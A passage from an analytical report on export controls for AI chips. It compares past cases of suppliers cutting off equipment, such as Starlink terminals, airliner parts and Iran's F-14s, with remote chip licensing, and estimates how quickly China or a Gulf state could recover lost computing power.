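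All of this comes from CNN's unnamed contact in Melitopol, and both Farm Equipment and the German broadcaster DW relied on CNN. The contact also said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could at least sell the harvesters for parts. Nobody seems to have reported whether the consultants succeeded.

CNN's account does not explain how the lock worked. Outsiders tracked the machines to a Chechen village through their GPS equipment, so some were probably still in radio contact after the theft. If the lock depended on a remote command, the thieves could have blocked it by disconnecting the antennas in time. Looters in a hurry did not think of this, but a government planning to seize a data centre probably would.

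A dispute over Polish trains gives a better idea of what specialists can do to a lock once they have the machine. No exporter was involved, since the manufacturer, Newag, and the railway are both Polish. According to London Reconnections, a Newag train belonging to the Lower Silesian Railways would not run in 2022 after an outside workshop, SPS, had serviced it, although the mechanics could find nothing wrong. SPS called in a group of hackers named Dragon Sector, who examined the onboard software and got trains running again. According to Railway Supply, they also found code that would make another train "break down" after a million kilometres, and a device that apparently allowed remote communication. After the press reported their success, a software update removed the method they had used.

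Newag denies the findings. RAILTARGET reports that Newag blames outside interference with the software, and that Newag and SPS have sued each other. Even by SPS's account, the lock was ordinary software with a way around it. A chip that accepts only signed licences would have no such bypass unless its designers had left one by mistake. But if they had, an isolated state would never install the update that removed it.

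### Satellite terminals that needed registering

Russia's army had no authorised access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Insider's *No connection* describes how the army imported terminals anyway and activated them in the names of front people in third countries. By late 2025, Russian units were using the terminals to steer drones at targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front line.

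The Russian terminals would have been hard to pick out, because about 200,000 Starlink terminals were in Ukraine and only half had arrived through official channels. Ukraine and SpaceX therefore drew up a list of permitted terminals instead of forbidden ones. By 31 January 2026 they had cut the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. On 2 February the defence minister announced that every user would have to register, and on 5 February SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals. The Warsaw think tank OSW (2026) reports that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

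Russian units felt the loss at once. Pro-war bloggers complained that command posts had no video feeds, and some troops went back to radios and field telephones. The Russian unit best known for the deep drone strikes stopped posting videos of them. The effect on the fighting is harder to measure. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. But 1 February was unusually violent, since the average for January and February was about 180 a day, and the count fell three days before the full cut-off. The Insider calculated that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. NATO officials credited the cut-off, although Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area.

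By 9 February, Russia was sending large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. These used the Yamal satellites, which orbit much higher than Starlink's, and soldiers complained that the dishes were bulky, lost the signal in wind or rain and could barely send a message. Other Russians paid Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals for them, and one Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers used a fake registration service to collect almost $6,000 and the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals. In August, Ukraine's security service said it had broken up two more schemes, according to Advanced Television's *Russia's Starlink rival looks to 2027 access* (2026).

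Russia has also been building a replacement, called Rassvet. *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026) reports a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russian forces were already using it. A Ukrainian intelligence official told Reuters that the network could not yet cover Ukraine continuously, according to Fakti's *Satellite War*. Russia plans to have 292 satellites by the end of 2027. The developer was testing satellites in 2023, so the cut-off did not start the project, though Ukraine's deputy intelligence chief says deployment is ahead of the original plan.

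### An ally loses data, then speed

Ukraine, a US partner that relied heavily on American services, has lost them several times. In autumn 2022 Musk ordered a Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region, according to The Insider. In March 2025 Washington paused military aid and then restricted the intelligence it shared. Nobody tampered with the weapons Ukraine already had, but crews of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had been aiming at coordinates supplied by the United States, and an officer quoted by the Daily Herald said these had stopped coming. Another officer received his last coordinate for a long-range drone strike on 3 March, two days before the date usually given for the restriction. Meduza (2025) reported that the cut also affected information about incoming Russian strikes.

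The pause in intelligence sharing lasted about a week. At talks on 11 March the United States and Ukraine provisionally agreed on a 30-day ceasefire, and the next day the American intelligence chief confirmed that sharing had resumed (Kyiv Independent, *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*). Washington had stopped all military aid at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the pressure on Ukraine came from losing intelligence. The military effect is also unclear. Russia advanced quickly during the pause in its own region of Kursk, part of which Ukraine had held since August 2024. But Ukraine had been losing ground there for months, and an analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk* warned against reading correlation as causation.

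On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones carrying terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour, and several operations failed. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day and rose again the day after, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). It resembled the limit SpaceX had introduced in January to help Ukraine against Russian drones. Ordinary communications continued, but interceptor drones could no longer chase Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly at more than 480 kilometres an hour. On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry said speeds had recovered (WSVN's *Ukraine's defense ministry says access to Starshield has been restored*). By 12 November the ministry was reporting the limit again, this time only over Russian-occupied territory, while SpaceX insisted nothing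 had changed (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*).

Ukraine still does not know for certain who imposed the limit on Starshield. Three officials quoted in Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) said the order came from the White House. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave it personally, according to the Reuters explainer *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*. Musk said the American military and ultimately the president decide such limits, the secretary of state said it was up to SpaceX, and President Trump denied involvement. Bellini writes in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* that the Pentagon's inspector general turned down a request from senators of both parties to investigate.

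At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. The Starshield limit could not have stopped those raids, because Starshield doesn't work over Russian territory and the drones that attack refineries don't use it. If Washington intended the limit as pressure over the refineries, it was withholding something Ukraine needed for a different purpose.

Ukraine appealed to Washington and to its supporters in Congress, but it had nothing to switch to. A retired American admiral told Voice of America's *Чи існують альтернативи Starlink?* that Ukraine was unlikely to have an alternative for three or four years. He estimated that Starshield had been available about 95 per cent of the time over the previous three years. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that Ukraine's NATO allies are now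 looking for systems of their own.

### A refinery without its email

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner backed by Russia's state oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then stopped serving Nayara. Sources told Reuters that this happened on a Tuesday, apparently 22 July (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data even though it had fully paid for its licences (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

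Nayara moved to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports that Microsoft restored everything about eight days after the cut-off, just before the court was due to hear the case. Nayara had called the services "critical" in its complaint, but after they were restored it said its business had suffered no disruption. Neither statement is strong evidence, because the company had a reason to exaggerate the harm in court and to play it down to its customers.

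Nayara had to run its refinery at a reduced rate, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Finding other tankers for a refinery that processes up to 400,000 barrels a day takes longer than replacing an email provider, which a company can do in days.

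### Airliners without their makers

Russian airlines depended on Western jets when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Boeing, Airbus and the main engine makers stopped supplying parts, maintenance and technical support, as Michigan Public (2022) reported that March. Foreign leasing companies owned more than two-fifths of the airlines' Airbus and Boeing jets and demanded them back. Some experts expected Russian commercial aviation to collapse within two weeks, but DW's *Sanctions* (2022) reported that it was still operating nine months later.

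A year after the cutoff, Russian airlines were flying 467 Airbus and Boeing jets, 86 per cent of the 544 they had flown before (Philip 2023, *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts*). Owners may have recovered some of the other 77 outside Russia. The airlines bought parts through friendly countries and took others from jets in storage. The consultancy Oliver Wyman says that this stripping had begun by July 2022 and that the Russian regulator approved it at the end of that year (*Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation*).

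The losses since then have been gradual. According to Odessa Journal, Russia's aviation chief said that airlines had to retire 58 aircraft in 2024 after accidents or because they could not repair them, which left 1,138. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service says the same official forecast that 109 foreign aircraft will leave service by 2030. The agency presents this as the most pessimistic scenario, but it would be less than a quarter of the Airbus and Boeing jets that were flying in early 2023. Oliver Wyman expected the whole Russian fleet to be 25 per cent smaller in 2033 than in January 2022.

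The embargo has also made flying less safe. Airbus's chief executive said that the planes were flying a lot while his company could not monitor or support them, according to Air Freight News' *Russian air travel is back, but aircraft lack service, parts*. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia is now dismantling new aircraft for parts and fitting handmade parts, Euromaidan Press reports. Ukraine has reason to exaggerate the danger, but it also estimates that Western-built aircraft still carry about 95 per cent of Russian passengers, which suggests that the embargo has grounded little of the fleet.

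### Iran's F-14s

Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s, with training and ten years of spare parts, and received the planes before the 1979 revolution made the two countries enemies. The American technicians left, and Washington imposed sanctions partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. According to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), the new government talked about selling the planes back. Iraq invaded in September 1980, and Farzin Nadimi, an analyst at the Washington Institute, says the Iranians quickly made the F-14s fully operational and brought back pilots they had purged.

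During its eight-year war with Iraq, Iran kept 20 to 30 of its F-14s flying, about a quarter to two-fifths of the fleet, and took parts from many of the others. It quickly used up its stock of parts and fired almost all its Phoenix missiles, the F-14's long-range weapon. It then copied some components, adapted an American anti-aircraft missile to replace the Phoenix, and bought parts through brokers and front companies. In 1985 American investigators arrested eight people in a case involving parts allegedly stolen from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon shredded them to keep their parts from reaching Iran. The aviation analyst Tom Cooper estimates that about ten Iranian F-14s were still working at the start of 2026.

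An Iranian officer told Smithsonian Magazine that technicians from Hughes, the manufacturer of the Phoenix missile, sabotaged 16 of the missiles at one air base before they went home. The rest were in guarded bunkers, and Iran later repaired all 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy. This is one side's account, but it suggests that rushed sabotage can miss most of a stockpile and that the damage may not be permanent.

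### The machines that make the chips

Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the Dutch company ASML and its customer TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could disable ASML's best machines if China invaded Taiwan. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Two of the sources said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down remotely, according to the Bangkok Post's version of the report. South China Morning Post also carried the report, as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, and The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) also describes the remote shutdown as a reported ability.

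Even if the report is accurate, disabling TSMC's machines is easier than revoking a hostile state's equipment. TSMC would presumably want them disabled, so it and ASML could act before an invader reached the factories. It is not publicly known whether ASML could still disable them after an invader had cut the cables, or how long Chinese engineers would need to get them working again.

### Seven cases side by side

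The Polish trains are not in the table because no supplier abroad cut them off.

| Equipment | What happened | What it depended on | First effect | What still worked a year later, or at the last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines from Melitopol, 2022 | Dealer reportedly switched them off | Electronics the dealer could reach | When the thieves tried to start them, within weeks | Unknown |
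| Russia's Starlink terminals, 2026 | SpaceX withheld service | Satellites and registration | Same day | After ten months: radio, cable, Russian satellites with patchy coverage |
| Ukraine's targeting data (2025) and Starshield (2026) | United States withheld data; someone limited Starshield | American intelligence and satellites | Hours to days | Data returned after a week; the speed limit came back in November 2026 |
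| Nayara's office software, 2025 | Microsoft withheld service | Microsoft's servers | Same day | Microsoft restored everything after about eight days |
| Russia's Western jets, 2022 | Makers withheld parts and support | Parts, maintenance, software updates | Months | 467 of 544 jets |
| Iran's F-14s, 1979 | United States withheld parts and support | Technicians, parts, missiles | Months to years | The fleet was ready for war in September 1980; 20 to 30 of 79 flew during the war |
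| ASML's lithography machines in Taiwan | Nobody has acted; reported ability only | Reported remote access | None | All of them |

### What carries over to AI chips

How quickly a cut-off took effect depended on what the equipment needed from outside while it was running. A Starlink terminal doesn't work without a satellite, so SpaceX could stop it in a day. A jet needs only occasional spare parts, which Russia and Iran could get elsewhere. An ordinary H100 is closer to the jet, since it does all its computing inside the state's own building. An operating licence would make a chip more like the terminal, except that the state could keep using the chip until its usage allowance ran out, a delay Russia's soldiers didn't have.

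The Starlink case also shows how an authority could stop smuggled chips that it doesn't know about and so can't revoke individually. SpaceX never had to identify the Russian terminals, because it cut off every unregistered terminal. An authority that signed licences only for registered chips would stop smuggled ones in the same way, provided the chips were built to need licences. Registration need not take long, since Ukraine gave users three days between announcing the list and enforcing it.

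False registration would be a bigger problem for chips than for Starlink terminals, though. Russia needed a willing Ukrainian for every few terminals, and any recruit might have been setting a trap, whereas one dishonest data-centre company could request licences for 10,000 chips at once. SpaceX also knows roughly where each terminal is, because its satellites have to aim a signal there, which makes it possible to limit speeds in occupied territory alone. A licence could reach a chip anywhere, so the authority would have to ask for proof of location separately.

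The Starshield limit blocked one use of the terminals and left others alone, much as flexHEG is supposed to block a large training run but not a small job. This was possible because every message passes through SpaceX's network. FlexHEG would run the equivalent check in a secure processor on the state's premises, where engineers can attack it. The limit is therefore good evidence that a supplier can restrict a service selectively, but it is no evidence that a restriction built into the customer's own hardware would hold.

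Wear gives an exporter much less leverage over chips than over aircraft. According to Odessa Journal, airliners need thorough inspections every 18 to 24 months and a deeper overhaul every 6 to 12 years. GPUs have no such maintenance schedule, and most faults in a cluster need only a reset or a common part. However, a machine shop may be able to copy a failed aircraft part, as Iran's did, whereas copying a dead GPU would take a leading-edge chip factory and the design files. A state that had both could make its own chips.

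A state would therefore replace dead chips by smuggling in whole ones, which is easier than it sounds. At an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, a 10,000-chip cluster loses about 900 chips a year. One shipment the size of the reported 2,400-chip smuggling case would cover those losses for more than two and a half years. The chips don't have to be new, as the cluster of second-hand V100s showed. Retired data-centre GPUs could be destroyed instead of resold, as the Navy's F-14s were shredded, but that would cost Western cloud companies money every year. Smuggled replacements would be much less useful if the state's chips had stopped because they lacked a licence, unless the smugglers could find chips of an older design that don't need one.

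Old equipment also loses value even when it still works. A retired American F-14 officer told Michigan Public that against an F-35 "a Tomcat would have no chance", though the plane had outclassed almost everything in the 1970s. The F-14 took decades to fall that far behind, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years. If an exporter can only withhold new chips, obsolescence may reduce the value of the old ones faster than any shortage of parts does.

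The Hughes technicians' case and the reported ASML plan both involve a short period when people friendly to the exporter still control the equipment. A foreign cloud company that expected a government to seize its data centre would also have such a period. With Petrie's 2025 design, its staff would only have to cut the power to the building, which would wipe every chip's usage allowance. With licences stored as files, they would also have to delete every copy. With today's H100s, cutting the power would not disable the chips, so the staff would have to destroy them by hand or leave them behind in working order.

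## How much AI capability would a state keep after its imported chips stopped?

If every imported chip that needs a licence to run stopped, and the state's engineers could not unlock any of them, the state's remaining AI capability would depend on its domestic chips, its older imports that run without a licence, any computing it rents abroad and the models it already has. It could also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, and its engineers would still know how to train new models.

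The chips and rentals determine how much computing the state can do, and the models and know-how affect what it gets out of that computing.

### China's computing power by source

The most detailed public estimates are for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up four sources of compute. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Smuggled and rented chips leave few records, so ChinaTalk estimated those with Monte Carlo simulations, which pick a random value for each uncertain input, work out the total and repeat this 200,000 times to see how widely the results vary.

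| Source | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had produced worldwide. The low and high ends of its range are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so this range is probably too wide.

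A companion article from ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing China's AI companies need, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts compared their estimates only after finishing, but the second analyst admits to a lot of "vibes-based guessing". A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech claiming 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If the speech used the common 16-bit measure, at which an H100 performs about one petaflop, this is close to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk places inside China.

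The lawful imports are mostly chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with American rules. About half of their computing power comes from 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025.

### Where the smuggling figures come from

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is the sum of 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025. The 2024 figure comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which modelled two ways of smuggling chips rather than counting the chips.

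The model covers two routes by which banned chips reach China. In the first, sellers in China get fairly small orders through foreign shell companies. Journalists found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips online in 2024 and confirmed 25 of them. The model assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. At middle values of 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, this route would bring in about 117,000 chips a year. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and send 40 to 99 per cent of them on to China. The model puts a 75 per cent chance on only the shell companies having mattered in 2024, a 20 per cent chance on both routes having mattered, and a 5 per cent chance on the whole framework being wrong. Its median estimate is about 140,000 chips, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

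The result depends heavily on how many large sellers there were. CNAS estimated from news reports that the average seller moved about 200 chips a year, and at that rate 75 sellers would have smuggled only 15,000. It assumed higher volumes because some reported orders were far larger and reporters may have missed more professional operations. But it warns that its model probably underestimates how hard smuggling is, because the model focuses on how large schemes could succeed. Two years earlier, CNAS (2023) had expected smugglers to manage thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

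*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a higher estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI first added up the public allegations, which came to about 282,000. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nine-tenths of that total, and Megaspeed says it has complied with the law. Epoch AI then assumed that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of smuggling, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, and combined the result with a separate estimate based on sellers inside China.

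These estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about Chinese sellers from CNAS, and ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each as a full H100. Epoch AI calculates that the CNAS model implies only about 103,000 H100-equivalents, because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were weaker A100s. A single court case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges.

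Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price implied by the Supermicro case, about $2.5 billion for 141,000 H100-equivalents, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This covers only one route, and customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but the gap makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

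### Chips a state makes itself

Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's domestic total. US revocation would not stop these chips from running, but many contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found computing dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. An embargo on such parts would not affect finished chips, but it could disrupt production of new ones.

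Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million from Nvidia. The main obstacle to higher output is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and that another 80,000 will probably use smuggled memory. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate for the 910C, these chips would provide about two-fifths of the computing power Huawei produces that year. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and thinks that, with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

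Other estimates of Huawei's size relative to Nvidia are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing output in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, on assumptions that it considers very generous to Huawei. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about the dies that do the arithmetic. It calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions a year if they made nothing else, but each die also needs memory to be a usable AI chip.

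Shipment counts, which don't measure computing power, make China look closer to self-sufficiency. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, by Baptista and Pan, cites the market researcher IDC, which counted 678,000 Nvidia chips and 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. The Nvidia figure is puzzling because Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

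An authority could also limit the equipment available to the state's chip factories. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and maintenance of chipmaking machines in China. This would slow the replacement of lost chips without affecting those already running.

### Computing rented abroad

Rented computing is the largest and least certain source in ChinaTalk's estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end adds up rentals reported by journalists and companies. The high end is roughly everything on the world market that Chinese firms could rent, so King thinks the actual figure is probably near the low end. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rentals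 could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

A state can't count on keeping rented computing in a crisis. The American rule of November 2026 gives foreign data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese firms 90 days to get a licence, according to HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*. The rule took effect on 19 November, so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027. But the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. That might leave much of the rented computing unaffected, since the largest single item in ChinaTalk's simulation is a Malaysian cluster for ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

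Cutting off one source can also increase the use of another. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect that tighter limits on renting could push Chinese firms towards buying or smuggling chips. If those chips had no lock, the authority would lose the ability to cut off that computing.

### How long it takes to make up the loss

A state can get back some of what it lost without any new chips, because AI developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing. Let *s* be the share of its computing that the state loses, and *g* the factor by which efficiency improves each year. At g = 3, a given amount of computing does three times as much useful work as it did a year earlier. After *t* months the state's output, compared with its output before the loss, is

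(1 − s) × g^(t/12)

This equals 1, meaning the state is back where it started, when

t = 12 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

A state that loses 60 per cent of its computing needs to become 2.5 times as efficient to make up the loss, which takes about 10 months at g = 3 and about 6 at g = 6. The table applies the formula to ChinaTalk's middle estimates for China and to a hypothetical state that loses 95 per cent.

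| What stops | Share lost | Months at g = 3 | Months at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All imported chips inside China | 32% | 4 | 3 |
| All imported chips inside China, and all rentals | 68% | 13 | 8 |
| Nearly all the chips of a state that makes none | 95% | 33 | 20 |

The 32 per cent in the first row would fall to 28 per cent with Epoch AI's lowest figure for smuggled chips and rise to 52 per cent with its highest. Both rows for China also assume that every chip it has imported could be stopped, although none is known to have a licence mechanism.

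Domestic chip production would shorten the recovery. If China had lost all its imported and rented chips at the start of 2026, it would have been left with about 904,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's expected production for the year would have nearly doubled that. With computing power doubling and efficiency tripling, AI output would grow about sixfold in a year, so China would have needed about 8 months to recover instead of 13. But Huawei's 2026 production relies partly on stockpiled foreign memory, so the same calculation for 2027 would be less favourable to China.

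### How reliable are the estimates of g?

The value of 3 comes mostly from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They compared more than 200 published language model results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent range was 5 to 14 months, or factors of 5.3 to 1.8 a year, so a value of 6 is slightly above the fast end. A state that had lost 60 per cent of its computing would need about 7 months to recover at the fast end and 18 or 19 at the slow end.

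The tests measured how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to how useful it is for work such as writing software. The data also stop in 2023. More recent figures tend to be informed guesses, such as the January 2025 estimate of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Losing chips could itself reduce *g*, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need computing power. If efficiency only doubled each year, recovery from a 60 per cent loss would take 16 months. A state could limit the damage by copying published methods, but it could not copy those that foreign companies keep secret. Know-how matters most here, because a state whose engineers can reproduce a new method from a short description will recover faster than one that has always bought its models ready-made.

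### Rivals become more efficient too

Recovering its old output does not restore the state's position relative to its rival. Suppose the state had a quarter of its rival's computing before the cut-off and used equally good methods. After losing 60 per cent, it has a tenth. If efficiency triples each year, the state's output is back to its old level ten months later, but its rival's output is now 2.5 times as high, so the state still has a tenth. Efficiency gains shared by both do not change this ratio, however large *g* is.

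The gap would probably widen, because the rival would be adding chips. Nvidia's expected 2026 output would provide about eight times as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates China has in total.

If the authority wants to stop a state from building a model with a particular dangerous capability, revocation delays the state by about the time in the table, or perhaps less if others publish such a model first. If the authority wants to stay ahead of the state, revocation helps until the state gets more chips.

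### Training new models and running old ones

A loss of chips affects training more than the use of models. A training run on the scale of Meta's Llama run would take about 89 days on 10,000 H100s and 221 days on 4,000, by which time the model might be out of date. If the chips stopped halfway through a run, the state could continue it on whatever chips were left, because developers regularly save their progress. But if the remaining chips were Huawei's, engineers would first have to adapt the training software to them, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's.

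China's leading developers have also relied on imported chips more than the national totals suggest. According to CNAS, the training hardware is known for 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that domestic chips have never been the main chips used by leading Chinese developers. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. If this is right, losing 32 per cent of the country's computing could remove most of the computing its best laboratories use for training. The government could reassign Chinese chips from other companies to those laboratories, but this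 would cause delay and set back the other companies' work.

There is some evidence that large training runs on Chinese chips are possible. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question worth a detailed evaluation. Even if Meituan's claim is true, other developers might still need much longer to train models on Chinese chips than on Nvidia's.

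Chips rented in other countries may be less useful for training. A ChinaTalk article says that connection delays probably prevent Chinese firms from using them for large runs. A reader disagreed and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. The reader's explanation seems more plausible, because all the chips in a training run can sit in one foreign building, and only commands, data and the finished model have to cross the border. The American government also says that Chinese companies have trained models in South-East Asian data centres.

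Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s, or in practice two servers with eight each. A state whose stock fell from 10,000 chips to 4,000 could run 250 copies instead of 625. If its army and intelligence services needed only 200, they would still have enough, and the loss would fall on companies and the public.

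H100-equivalents are a poor measure of the capacity to run models, because speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. ChinaTalk counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 in its table but says it is arguably better at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's lawful imports would come to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 460,000. Chinese chips would need recounting too, but stopping every import would probably reduce China's ability to run models by more than 32 per cent.

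A state that could no longer train good models could still download Chinese ones, which 80,000 Hours estimates are about six and a half months behind the best American models. A state that had never been able to train anything better would lose nothing by relying on them. An isolated state could bring in new models on a hard drive.

China is in a different position because its own developers supply many of the best open models. If they lost their chips, fewer new open models would appear. If China got no new models for a year and American developers continued at the same pace, its best models would be about 18 months behind American ones, instead of six and a half. Other countries that depend on Chinese models would fall behind too, including some that had no part in the dispute.

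### A state that makes no chips

Gulf states make no advanced AI chips, so almost all the computing they have at home runs on imports. A hypothetical Gulf state with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 95,000 in chips that need licences and 5,000 in older chips that don't, would lose 95 per cent of its computing when the licences ran out. It would need 33 months to recover at g = 3, against 13 for China in the worse case above, and 20 months at g = 6. It could not make replacements, and an exporter willing to stop its chips would presumably also refuse to sell it more. If it had no old chips, the formula would give no recovery time, because efficiency gains don't help a state with no working chips.

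Even so, the 5,000 old chips could run about 310 copies of a trillion-parameter open model. That might be enough for the government's own needs, such as translation or document analysis, but not for a national AI service or a business renting computing to foreigners. The state would lose most of its commercial AI industry and any ability it had to train large models. Whether that changes its behaviour depends on how much it had staked on the industry.

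The Gulf state could try to rent computing abroad, as Chinese firms do. Providers in countries allied with the authority would probably refuse, and providers elsewhere might lack the chips. A state that makes its own chips has a second advantage, since it can sell or trade some of them for things it needs.

### If only new chips need permission

These calculations assume that the authority can stop every imported chip, but the firmware and hardware described earlier would go into chips not yet sold. Tang and Tran write that even Nvidia's software for reporting a chip's location appears to work only on recent, Blackwell-class chips, and Nvidia says the software cannot disable a chip.

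Most of China's imports are older than that. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers received about 280,000 smuggled chips in 2025 and that about half were Blackwells. Those Blackwells would amount to about 350,000 H100-equivalents, or a sixth of the computing inside China. Even if the authority could stop every one of them, China would make up the loss in only about two months at g = 3.

The number of imported chips without locks may still grow. In January 2026 the United States began to allow sales to China of the H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy almost a million under the new policy. Those chips would have more than twice the computing power of all China's lawful imports so far. Nvidia's near-zero revenue from China suggests that few had arrived by August, partly because Beijing also restricts purchases. Any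 that arrive before a lock exists would be exempt from revocation for as long as they work.

The exemption for older chips matters less each year to a state that keeps importing. Suppose new chips start to need licences and a state doubles its stock of computing every year with imports. Half its computing needs licences after one year, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. A loss of seven-eighths would take 23 months to make up at g = 3 and 14 months at g = 6. A Gulf state that built most of its data centres after the change would therefore be almost as exposed as if all its chips needed licences.

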